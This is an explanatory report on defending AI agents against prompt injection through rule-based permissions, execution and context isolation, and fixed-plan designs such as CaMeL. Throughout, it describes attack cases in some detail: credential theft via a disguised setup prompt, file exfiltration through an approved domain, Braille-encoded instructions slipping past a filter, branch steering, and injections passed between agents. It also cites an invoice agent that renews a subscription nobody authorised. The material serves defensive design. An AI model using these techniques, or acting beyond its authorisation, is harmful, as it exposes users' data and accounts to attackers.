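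In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule for covering more than theft. He soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although untrusted input can still trigger harmful changes without access to private data. Meta says that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in an answer, and that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Anthropic measured this last problem by slipping one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. Approval may therefore add little protection to a design that relies on it to justify combining all three properties.

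Meta's rule applies only "until" a condition is met, so designers also need to know when they can drop the rule. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most approval requests. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package recommended in ordinary-looking setup instructions. The result is strong evidence about the 72 scenarios tested, but these all involved coding agents, so it gives less reason to let a general assistant read strangers' pages, private files and outgoing mail in one context.

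### Privileges that fall with each source

Willison and Bista's rule of thumb, which David C repeats, lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote what it reads, so it depends on authors as well as on abilities. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, turn this into a precise check. If *X* is the set of people and agents whose information influenced an action, the permitted actions are

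Permitted(*X*) = { *a* : every member of *X* may perform *a* }

Adding someone to *X* can only remove actions from the list. In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. The update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. Colleagues with the same rights can therefore combine private data, each other's documents and real actions. The Rule of Two would allow this combination only if those documents counted as trustworthy.

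The check must use the author's identity as well as the text. If an authorised colleague and an attacker write exactly the same document, a deterministic defence that receives only the text and the request will make the same decision in both cases. It will therefore either follow the attacker's instructions or reject the colleague's.

The order in which an agent reads documents also matters. Suppose one person may perform only action 1 and another only action 2, and each action needs a document from the person who may perform it. An agent that reads both documents before acting can perform neither action, but one that reads the first document, acts, and then reads the second can perform both. If a single action depends on both documents, the agent can perform it only if both authors may, whatever the reading order.

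The email to Dana is an action of that kind. It depends on the venue's website, and the venue has no right to send mail from the user's account, so the falling-privilege rule, applied literally, blocks the task even if the website is honest. To allow the email, the designer would have to add an endorsement, a deliberate exception that lets untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose. Conflux leaves messages to separate rules on visibility and consent, and its security proof does not cover them.

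The proof also doesn't guarantee confidentiality, or that an authorised action has a safe recipient or amount. It depends on accurate provenance, the record of which sources and steps produced each piece of data. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, it no longer takes the attacker's lack of permission into account. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about utility, and their AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so the runs did not test whether Conflux stops harmful actions.

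These rules don't establish whether an action belongs to the task. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor and amount are permitted, and nobody has attacked the agent, but the company never authorised it to enter into a new contract. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that software has trouble drawing this boundary automatically because there is no fixed program to analyse, only a request in ordinary language that may leave out important details. The rest of the context might supply them, but it may also contain hostile text that would then influence the permissions. A designer can set permanent limits for each component in advance, but the narrower limits for a particular request have to come from the user's words or another trusted source.

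### A boundary in the wrong place

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a compromised procurement agent whose boundary enclosed vendor messages, contracts and payments together, which gave the agent all three of Meta's properties. The company had checked the agent's permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents had come to rely on its outputs without checking them.

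A better boundary would separate vendor correspondence from payments. One component could read the messages and pass on only an invoice number and an amount, and another could check these against the purchase order before paying. The minor tool that the attacker compromised would then have no access to contracts or money.

The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, recommends this kind of division, with separate agents for different functions and strict control over what passes between them. It suggests roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the venue task, an Orchestrator would plan the steps, a Reader would compare the documents, and an Actuator would send the email. No agent should be able to change its own privileges, and any authority one agent delegates to another should expire.

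Even well-placed boundaries need checking each time an agent calls a tool. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support system granted broad access at start-up and did not recheck it after an attacker compromised the scheduling component. The attacker could use account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request. Because the agents were poorly separated, the attacker could also reach the ones handling billing and refunds.

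The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The venue request may already fall outside that advice, because the contract is private and the email could misinform Dana about the cost of cancelling.

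## Isolating search, file access, memory and conversation

Execution isolation restricts what each component's software can reach. The designer runs each component in its own process, container or virtual machine, limits its network connections and gives it its own credentials. (A container gives programs a private view of files and the network, while a virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system.) Context isolation restricts the text a component's model receives, so that each call to the model contains only what that component needs.

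An assistant can easily have execution isolation without context isolation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate context isolation in any of the agents it examined.

### What each kind stops

Suppose the designer of the venue assistant puts the page fetcher, the file tool and the mail tool in separate containers with separate passwords, but lets one model read all their results. An attacker who exploits a bug in the page fetcher to run code there can't reach the contract or the mail password. But hidden text on the page enters the shared context and can start the same attack as the council page. The model can then pass data from one container to another without any container exceeding its permissions.

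Suppose a fresh model reads only the page and returns only the cancellation terms, but every component runs under the user's account. The hidden text no longer reaches a model that has the file tool. But if the fresh model can run shell commands, perhaps to unpack a download, the text can make it open the private file directly. The operating system allows this because the command runs under the user's account. Neither kind of isolation prevents the page from giving false cancellation terms.

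Context isolation works best when the software enforces it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a testing framework in which an orchestrator, a model that divides up the work, calls specialist models. Each specialist starts with an empty history and receives one message from the orchestrator. It sees the original request or another specialist's results only if the orchestrator includes them in that message. This isolation also removes information that a specialist might need to notice a problem. When the overall task was harmful, the orchestrators split it into narrow instructions that did not reveal the aim.

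Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, combine both kinds. An agent that reads only trusted data holds an access token for all the user's resources. Another agent handles untrusted data, with a fresh context each time and a token that opens, for example, only one folder of a cloud drive. Its shell commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. No attack succeeded in their tests, but they counted an attack as stopped if the system warned the user. The system gave about 1.5 warnings per AgentDojo task. Average response time rose by 63% on AgentDojo and by 215% on a set of operating-system tasks.

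In the venue task, the two kinds of isolation could look like this.

| Component | What its software can reach | What its model reads |
|---|---|---|
| File access | The contract, read-only; no network | The contract, to extract the venue's name |
| Web search | The public web; no files or logins | The venue's name and the pages it fetches |
| Memory | Its own store; no network | Nothing in this task |
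| Conversation | The chat window, with remote images blocked | The user's messages |
| Comparison | Nothing | The contract and the cancellation page |
| Sending mail | The address book, and a login that can only send | No model: ordinary code sends the text to Dana |

The chat window can show the comparison to the user without adding it to the conversation model's context. If the comparison were added, a hostile sentence from the venue's page could influence the model's answers to everything the user asks afterwards.

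### IsolateGPT: a hub and one environment per app

In *IsolateGPT* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, Wu, Roesner and colleagues built an assistant that treats every app as potentially hostile. Each app comes from an outside developer and consists of a description in ordinary language and functions that a model can call. A central hub deals with the user, and each app runs in a "spoke" with its own model and memory. A request to email a report from a cloud drive proceeds as follows.

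1. The hub's operator, which is ordinary code without a language model, receives the request.
2. The hub's planner, which is a model, reads the request, earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps. It selects the mail app and predicts that the drive app will have to help.
3. The operator starts the mail app's spoke. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any stored data the app needs.
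4. The mail spoke's model needs the file but has no direct connection to the drive app. It asks the hub for the function. The hub replies with the required format for requests and answers, and a temporary identifier in place of the drive app's name.
5. The mail spoke fills in the request. The software drops it if the format is wrong, and otherwise the user decides whether to let it through.
6. The drive spoke returns the file in the agreed format, again with the user's permission. The mail app needs a further approval to send the message, because nobody can undo that.

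Software can check a date, a number or a web address, but a person still has to check free text. Users can grant permission once, for a session or permanently, but irreversible actions need approval every time. If a request does not fit the hub's plan, the permission dialog includes a warning. To isolate execution, each spoke runs as a separate process with limited access to the operating system, and it can connect only to its app's own internet domain.

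Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. The attacks were attempts to take over other apps or steal data from them or from the assistant's memory. Against the version without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission dialog, always with a warning, and the rest failed. IsolateGPT's attack success rate therefore depends on how many people would click "allow", which the test did not measure. The rate could be close to 7.6%, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

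Isolation did not reduce utility in these tests. Both versions got the right final answer in 95% of tasks that required apps to exchange data. The delay depended on how many apps took part.

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps exchanging data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

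With IsolateGPT, about three-quarters of requests took less than 30% longer, but those with several apps took roughly twice as long. Most of the extra time was spent planning and retrieving memories in every spoke. Current models are faster than GPT-4 was, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times. The test software granted every permission automatically, so the times don't include the user's reading and clicking. In a sample of 10% of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

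Wu and colleagues did not try to stop attacks inside a single app. An attacker can still use a hostile message to take over the mail app's model and misuse the app's permissions. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt IsolateGPT and tested it on AgentDojo, attacks affected 72.16% of tasks, compared with 81.44% for an unprotected agent. Their attacks included injections within one app and false information that contained no instruction, such as a phishing link in a news story. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, ran IsolateGPT's published code on the same benchmark and found an attack success rate of 0%, but a utility of only 6.25%. The 0% means little when utility is that low, so Kim and colleagues' result is the better guide to how much risk remains after apps are separated.

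### AgentSys: a separate context for every tool result

Wen and colleagues' own design, AgentSys, isolates individual tool results instead of whole apps. They were concerned that an injected instruction stays in an ordinary agent's context, where the model rereads it before every later step. On tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived in the first result, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third.

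Suppose the main agent needs colleagues' email addresses from a web page. Before it receives anything from the page, it declares the fields it will accept, such as a list of names and email addresses. The software fetches the page and gives it to a new worker agent, along with the declared fields and a short record of earlier tool calls. The worker does not get the user's request or the conversation. It fills in the fields and returns them to the main agent, which receives nothing else from the page. The software then discards the worker's context.

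Because the main agent commits in advance to what it will ask for, the page's content cannot make it ask for more. However, the check on the returned data confirms only that it is valid JSON, a common format for structured data, and does not enforce the declared fields.

A worker may need more tools to fill in its fields. If it tries to use a tool that can change something, such as one that sends messages, another model, the validator, checks the call. The validator receives the user's request, the record of calls and the proposed call, but no raw tool results. If it rejects the call, a further model removes from the worker's material any passages that look like instructions, and the worker tries again, up to a limited number of times.

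Wen and colleagues tested several versions on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Version | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Validator and deletion, but one shared context | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Separate contexts only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |

Separate contexts provide most of the security, and the other two parts recover the lost utility. Wen and colleagues attribute the full system's small advantage over the undefended agent to the main agent's shorter context, which helps the model keep to the task. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent (3.25 million against 0.82 million). On ASB, a benchmark with ten other scenarios, its attack success rate was 4.25%.

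AgentSys was also tested against attacks designed for it. One attack, an instruction to the worker to add an extra field to its answer, raised the attack success rate to 1.43%. Another, which a model refined repeatedly, reached 2.06%. These figures are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. The refined attack succeeded in 6.94% of banking cases but in less than 1% of cases in each of the other three settings.

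The remaining weakness is text, because a field meant for a name can also contain an instruction, and the validator does not check the main agent's own tool calls. A designer can reduce this risk by rejecting undeclared fields and using numbers, dates or fixed choices wherever the task allows. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes another precaution. An agent that reads mail passes a structured summary to a second agent and has no tool for sending mail, so a hostile message cannot make it send anything. The summary still includes text that could mislead the second agent.

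AgentSys isolates contexts only. If its workers can run code, the designer has to add the containers, network limits and separate logins.

### How Anthropic contains Claude in three products

Anthropic has concentrated on execution isolation. Its *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three designs and several ways they failed. Willison (2026) welcomed the detail, because makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them.

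In the web product, claude.ai, code that Claude writes runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. The files last for one session, and the container cannot reach the user's computer. This isolation mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers separate. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's local files.

Claude Code is a programming tool that would be of little use without access to a developer's files and command line. Its users can usually tell what a command will do, so the first version asked them to approve every command, file change and network connection. They soon paid less attention to the requests. Permission requests fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that lets Claude read files and change those in the project folder, but blocks the network by default.

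A test in February 2026 showed why both file and network limits matter. A researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work from a colleague. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Context isolation would not have helped, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking access to either the credentials or the outside server would have stopped the theft.

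Claude Cowork, the desktop product, is for office workers who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so its security boundary does not rely on them to do so. Claude's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared with it. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a limited session token that can be cancelled separately.

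At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so users had no working assistant if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the program that calls the model outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It also moved locally installed connectors, which link Claude to other software, outside the machine, partly because some need direct access to programs on the computer. Those connectors now need the same scrutiny as any other program the user installs.

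Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise. In all three products, these boundaries limit what Claude can do after an injection, but a hostile document and a private one can still end up in the same context. Anthropic says subagents can help by returning structured facts instead of raw text, but warns against trusting those facts more than other tool results just because they came from the system's own agent.

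### Isolation that fails without an error message

**Shared disks.** Two components in separate containers can still influence each other through a folder that both can open. Kim and colleagues tested this with an attacker who could write only to a shared folder and an agent that could also open a private one. The attacker planted text in file names and contents, and with no defence, an agent running GPT-4o was affected in every task. In an assistant, the web component might save a page that the file component later opens as though the user had written it. Notes kept between sessions can carry text across in the same way.

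A file that one component created and another read is a sign that the two are not isolated. A designer can test for this by saving a harmless, unique phrase through the web component and searching the other components' contexts for that phrase. Anthropic's staff did something similar after they posted the successful phishing prompt in a Slack discussion and realised that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker phrase so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

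Designers should also check what the software reads at startup. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run a command before the user answered.

**Shared logins.** In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant in which an orchestrator directed a database agent and a mail agent. The database agent could open a private table only if the current user had permission. An attacker without permission planted an instruction in a public record. When an authorised employee asked an ordinary question, the database agent read the record, used the employee's access to collect social security numbers, and sent the orchestrator an instruction to have them emailed, which the orchestrator passed to the mail agent. At least one attack worked against four of the five models tested, all from 2025.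 Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the main test.

No access check failed, because the employee was entitled to see the data. The problem appears as a query that the user's question did not require, but if all the components use one account, the log will not show which of them made it. A simple way to test for a shared account is to cancel one component's credentials and see whether another component also stops working.

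Claude Cowork could connect only to approved domains, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher reported that a file in the shared folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was an approved domain.

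Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function available there. It added a filter inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. IsolateGPT's limit of one domain per app has the same gap if strangers can open accounts on that domain, because an attacker could have stolen data uploaded to their own account. The log records only a successful upload to an approved address. Designers can check for the gap by trying to send a harmless file from inside the sandbox to a second account at each approved service.

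**Attacks on the hub.** In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, isolation stopped a hostile ride-hailing app from adding $10 to a rival's fare. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) made a similar attack work by targeting the hub, where a model read each app's raw output to choose the next step. The hostile app returned an instruction to report a higher fare for its rival, and the hub did so. Another message claimed that fare apps were compromised, and the hub stopped before querying the honest one. Li and colleagues also put an instruction in the hostile app's description that made the planner leave out the rival.

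The apps' processes remained separate throughout, but an honest app's result changed and a step was missing from the plan. A designer can test whether components depend on each other by repeating a request with one component's output replaced by neutral text. If the components are independent, the other results should stay the same.

Using a more resistant model in the hub may not be enough. When Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini for the other agents, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the suspicious wording never reached the orchestrator. A safer hub is ordinary code that follows a plan made before any untrusted content arrives and passes values along without interpreting them.

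Strong isolation can also hide failures from security teams. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring. Designers should therefore log what crosses each boundary, and do so outside the isolated component so that it cannot alter the log if it is compromised.

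## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

An ordinary assistant chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one, so every page it opens can influence what it does next. A designer can prevent this by having a model write the whole plan while its context contains only trusted text, mainly the user's request. Any hostile text the assistant reads later then can't add steps to the plan.

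### Two models and a controller

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) divides the work between two models. The planner model, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, receives the user's request and can call tools. The reader model, or quarantined LLM, processes untrusted text and has no tools. Designers should expect the reader model to "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores their results in named variables, and gives the planner model only the names.

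Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The planner model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so and reports only that it has finished.
3. The planner model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the reader model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The planner model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller substitutes the summary when it displays the reply.

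An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but the planner model never reads the email or the summary. Willison allows one exception, when the reader model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner model.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner model. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, including text copied from a hostile page. The reader model's output can also manipulate the user, for instance into pasting a block of encoded private data into an attacker's website.

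Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a further weakness, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner model correctly plans to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. But the reader model extracts the details, so anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant will then send the document there without departing from its plan.

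The pattern therefore protects an assistant's control flow (which steps run and in what order) but not its data flow (the values those steps receive).

### CaMeL: a program whose values carry labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the two models and also protects the data flow. The planner model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models write well. A custom interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against a security policy.

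For the request to compare the venue contract with the venue's website and email Dana, a simplified program might look like this:

```
contract = open_file("venue contract")
venue = reader("Which venue is this?", contract, returns=ShortText)
page = fetch_top_result(venue + " cancellation terms")
result = reader("Compare the cancellation terms", contract, page,
                returns=Comparison)
if result.changed:
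    send_mail(to=address_book("Dana"), body=result.summary)
else:
    tell_user("The terms have not changed.")
```

Each call to `reader` starts the reader model, which must answer in the format the program specifies. A `Comparison` has a yes-or-no field, `changed`, and a text field, `summary`. The planner model writes all of this before anyone opens the contract or the website, so it needs each tool's return format in advance.

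As the program runs, the interpreter attaches a label to every value. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes their two parts: Sources, which record where the value came from, and Readers, which list who may see it. A value computed from several others inherits the sources and restrictions of all of them. In the venue program, the labels would be roughly as follows.

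| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `contract` | The user's files | The user |
| `venue` | The user's files, through the reader model | The user |
| `page` | The venue's website | Anyone |
| `result` | The user's files and the website, through the reader model | The user |
| Dana's address | The user's request and the address book | The user |

A policy is a short function that the interpreter runs before a tool call. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for mail might require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the message. Dana's address meets the first condition because the user named Dana and the address book supplied the address. If the user had asked the assistant to write to the contact person listed on the website, the address would have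 the website as a source, and the interpreter would refuse the call or ask the user. The same check catches the false address in Bob's case.

The venue program fails the second condition even if the website is honest. Only the user may read the contract, so only the user may read a comparison based on it. A similar policy for web searches would stop the program earlier, because the venue's name comes from a private file. The designer has to provide a way to authorize both releases, either by asking the user or by treating the words "email Dana" as permission. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users tire of approval requests. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

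Splitting the work between two models also helps with privacy. The company that runs the planner model receives the user's request but none of the files or web pages. Extracting values is easier than writing a program, so a smaller model may be good enough for the reader. That model could run on the user's own computer. A cloud model could then plan the venue task without its provider receiving the contract.

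### What a hostile page can still change

Text on the venue's website can't add a line to the program. Even if it completely determines the reader model's output, it can't make the assistant open another file, write to a second recipient or call a payment tool. It can influence only `result.changed` and `result.summary`.

The page can still do harm through those two values. It could falsify the comparison or add a sentence to the summary urging Dana to pay a deposit into a new account. The reader model also has the contract in its context, so the page could get it to copy irrelevant clauses into the email. Once the user has accepted Dana as a reader, the mail policy would allow all of this. The page could also make the reader model report that nothing has changed, and then the program would take its `else` branch and Dana would receive no email.

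Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this last kind of manipulation branch steering. The attacker can't add a path to the program but can influence which existing path it takes. They studied it in computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at its screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent's plan has to anticipate many possible screens. Their programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models working without it.

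One of Foerster and colleagues' attacks hides a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The program includes a step that finds and closes cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and opens the attacker's site. A policy can separate safe emails from unsafe ones by recipient, but it can't judge a click at certain coordinates without knowing what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried two other checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the location. They also built an attack against each, so neither offers the kind of guarantee that the fixed program does.

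A designer can limit branch steering by making sure that every branch an attacker could choose is acceptable. For example, the venue program could send Dana an email whether or not the terms have changed, and take the link to the page from the user's own bookmarks.

### What the first version cost

The original tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published AgentDojo results with their own measurements of an agent with no defence.

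| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Utility without attacks | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Utility under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |

Without an attack, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. This difference disappeared under attack, probably because the injections also kept the undefended agent from completing its legitimate tasks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that, for the median task, CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, although the medians in their table give ratios of about 1.8 and 2.2. The averages are higher, at 3.6 and 6.1 times, because some tasks used far more tokens than the median.

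Their own defence was a model that rewrites every tool result to remove suspicious instructions. It also had an attack success rate of 0.0%, and its utility without attacks was 74.1%, so it looked better than CaMeL on the standard benchmark. In one of the attacks they then designed against it, they wrote the hostile instruction in Braille characters. The filter flagged these as a possible danger but still translated them into plain English, and the agent received the instruction and followed it. Under CaMeL, the translated instruction would have reached only the reader model. The filter's score depended on which attacks the benchmark contained, whereas CaMeL's fixed program blocks new steps however the attacker words the request.

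To reduce the overhead, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends reusing plans for repeated requests and replacing the reader model with ordinary parsing code wherever the data has a fixed structure. Together, these measures reduced token use and delay by up to half in internal tests. The paper also suggests batching, such as extracting the amounts from 100 receipts in one prompt. This weakens the isolation, because a hostile receipt could then change the amounts extracted from the others.

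Planning in advance can even save tokens. In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna reported in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a computer-use version of CaMeL used about a fifth as many tokens per successful task as an ordinary agent. Its planner model writes one plan at the start, and most of the work takes place in calls to the reader model. Another protected design in the same tests, SA-CUA, used 7.5 times as many planner tokens as the ordinary agent, largely because its planner needs a long prompt explaining how to query and endorse values. These averages cover only successful runs, so CaMeL's figure may partly reflect shorter tasks.

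### Choosing how much freedom the plan needs

Many tasks don't need a program as flexible as CaMeL's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Five of the designs control how far outside content can affect the agent's actions, and the table below orders them roughly from most restrictive to most flexible.

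| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted content can still change | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results | None of the model's choices | Customer service, such as finding an order or a settings page |
| Map-reduce | A separate reader model handles each document and gives a tightly limited answer | The answer about that document | Finding invoices, screening CVs, recommending products from reviews |
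| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any results | The details passed to those tools | Database questions, routine email and calendar jobs |
| Dual model | The planner model handles variable names and the reader model handles their contents | The contents of the variables | Booking appointments, software engineering with outside documentation |
| Code-then-execute | The planner model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The contents of the variables and the choice of existing branches | Email and booking tasks with several dependent steps |

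Suppose an AI assistant has to move all of a user's tax documents into one folder. Under plan-then-execute, it commits to using only a search command and a move command, but text in a hostile file could still cause the model to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Under map-reduce, a separate reader model looks at each file and answers only whether it is a tax document. Ordinary code then moves the files marked "yes". The text in a hostile file can cause that file to be moved to the wrong place, but it can't affect any other file.

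The restrictive patterns trade some useful abilities for security. An action selector could open the venue contract and the website for the user, but it couldn't compare them, because their contents never reach the model. Map-reduce suits the tax documents, where each decision concerns one file, but not the venue comparison, which needs both texts in the same context.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals with hostile text in the user's message. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system translates the request into a database query. It then deletes the customer's message from the context before the model writes its reply. Designers can combine this pattern with any of the other five, none of which stops an injection typed or pasted into the user's request.

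### Checking the plan before any tool runs

A complete plan can also be inspected before the assistant does anything. ACE, which Li and colleagues built in response to their attacks on IsolateGPT, does this. CaMeL's planner model reads and trusts the descriptions of the available tools, but an outside developer could write a hostile one, like the description that made IsolateGPT's planner leave out a rival ride-hailing app. ACE therefore plans without knowing which apps the user has installed.

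1. From the user's request alone, a model invents the apps it would need, such as a "document loader" and a "text summariser", and writes a program that uses them.
2. Another model matches each invented app with installed ones. It judges every pair separately, so one app's description can't exclude a competitor. If several combinations would work, ACE prefers one that needs fewer permissions.
3. Ordinary code traces the data through the program. It would reject a plan that passes bank details labelled "financial" to a mail app cleared only for "personal" data.
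4. The program runs, with each app in its own container.

ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that use one app's output to try to make the assistant call another app. This was expected because the planning models never read app output. The test checked only whether the attacker's app ran, so it didn't measure whether false content could replace an honest app's output. With the best pair of models, ACE completed 75.2% of the legitimate tasks. Most failures occurred in step 2, where ACE found the right app in only 82.1% of cases. Users also have to label all their data sources correctly, because the check in step 3 can't detect a leak from a source with a missing or wrong label.

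CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, adds advance checking to CaMeL itself. It converts the planner model's program into a diagram of states, one for each point in the program, and records which tool runs there and whether its arguments come from a trusted source. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram, then tests rules like this one:

**AG**(*send_message* ⇒ *recipient_trusted*)

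**A** means "on every path" and **G** means "at every point", so the rule forbids the program from ever sending a message to an address from an untrusted source. One three-line program reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's address with the reader model and sends him a message. The checker finds the path that breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT prompts the planner model with a description of that path and a request for a better program. The planner model has not yet processed any untrusted content, so it can revise the plan without risk of injection.

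Some rules concern a whole plan and not a single call. An analyst's assistant in a company's security team might have to close or escalate every incident ticket that it opens:

**AG**(*create_ticket* ⇒ **AF**(*resolve* ∨ *escalate*))

Here **F** means "eventually" and ∨ means "or". CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't detect that a later call is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for such an assistant. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had mostly chosen faults that CaMeL cannot express.

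Checking a plan in advance can't replace the checks that CaMeL makes while the program runs. On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects. The other six depend on facts such as who has access to a shared file when the program runs. CaMeLoT also assumes that every uncertain source is untrusted and that every loop can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

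Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The plan failed under both systems on 22 tasks. The systems gave the same result on 59 of the remaining 75, passing 42 and blocking 17. Blocking those 17 legitimate tasks is a drawback of strict policies, though CaMeLoT at least blocked them before using any tools or reader models.

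A plan can also obey every security rule without doing what the user wanted. CaMeLoT can derive extra rules from the user's request, such as one that permits only the side effects the user asked for. A language model chooses from ten fixed types of rule, and ordinary code turns its choices into formulas. The model identified exactly the right set of state-changing tools for 85 of the 97 tasks. If derived correctly, such a rule might have stopped the invoice agent in OpenAI's example from renewing a subscription without being asked.

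### When one agent's data becomes another agent's instruction

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many assistants consist of an orchestrator and several specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is safe if every agent runs CaMeL. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

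1. The orchestrator's planner model writes its program: query the database agent, summarise the answer and pass the summary to the notification agent.
2. The database agent runs the query it had planned and returns the records, including the planted instruction.
3. The orchestrator's reader model summarises the records. The instruction survives in the summary, but the orchestrator's program stays the same.
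4. The program inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
5. The notification agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner model reads the planted instruction and writes a program that also emails the data to the attacker.

Every agent followed its own plan exactly. The attack worked because the summary was untrusted data in the orchestrator and became a trusted instruction when it reached the notification agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

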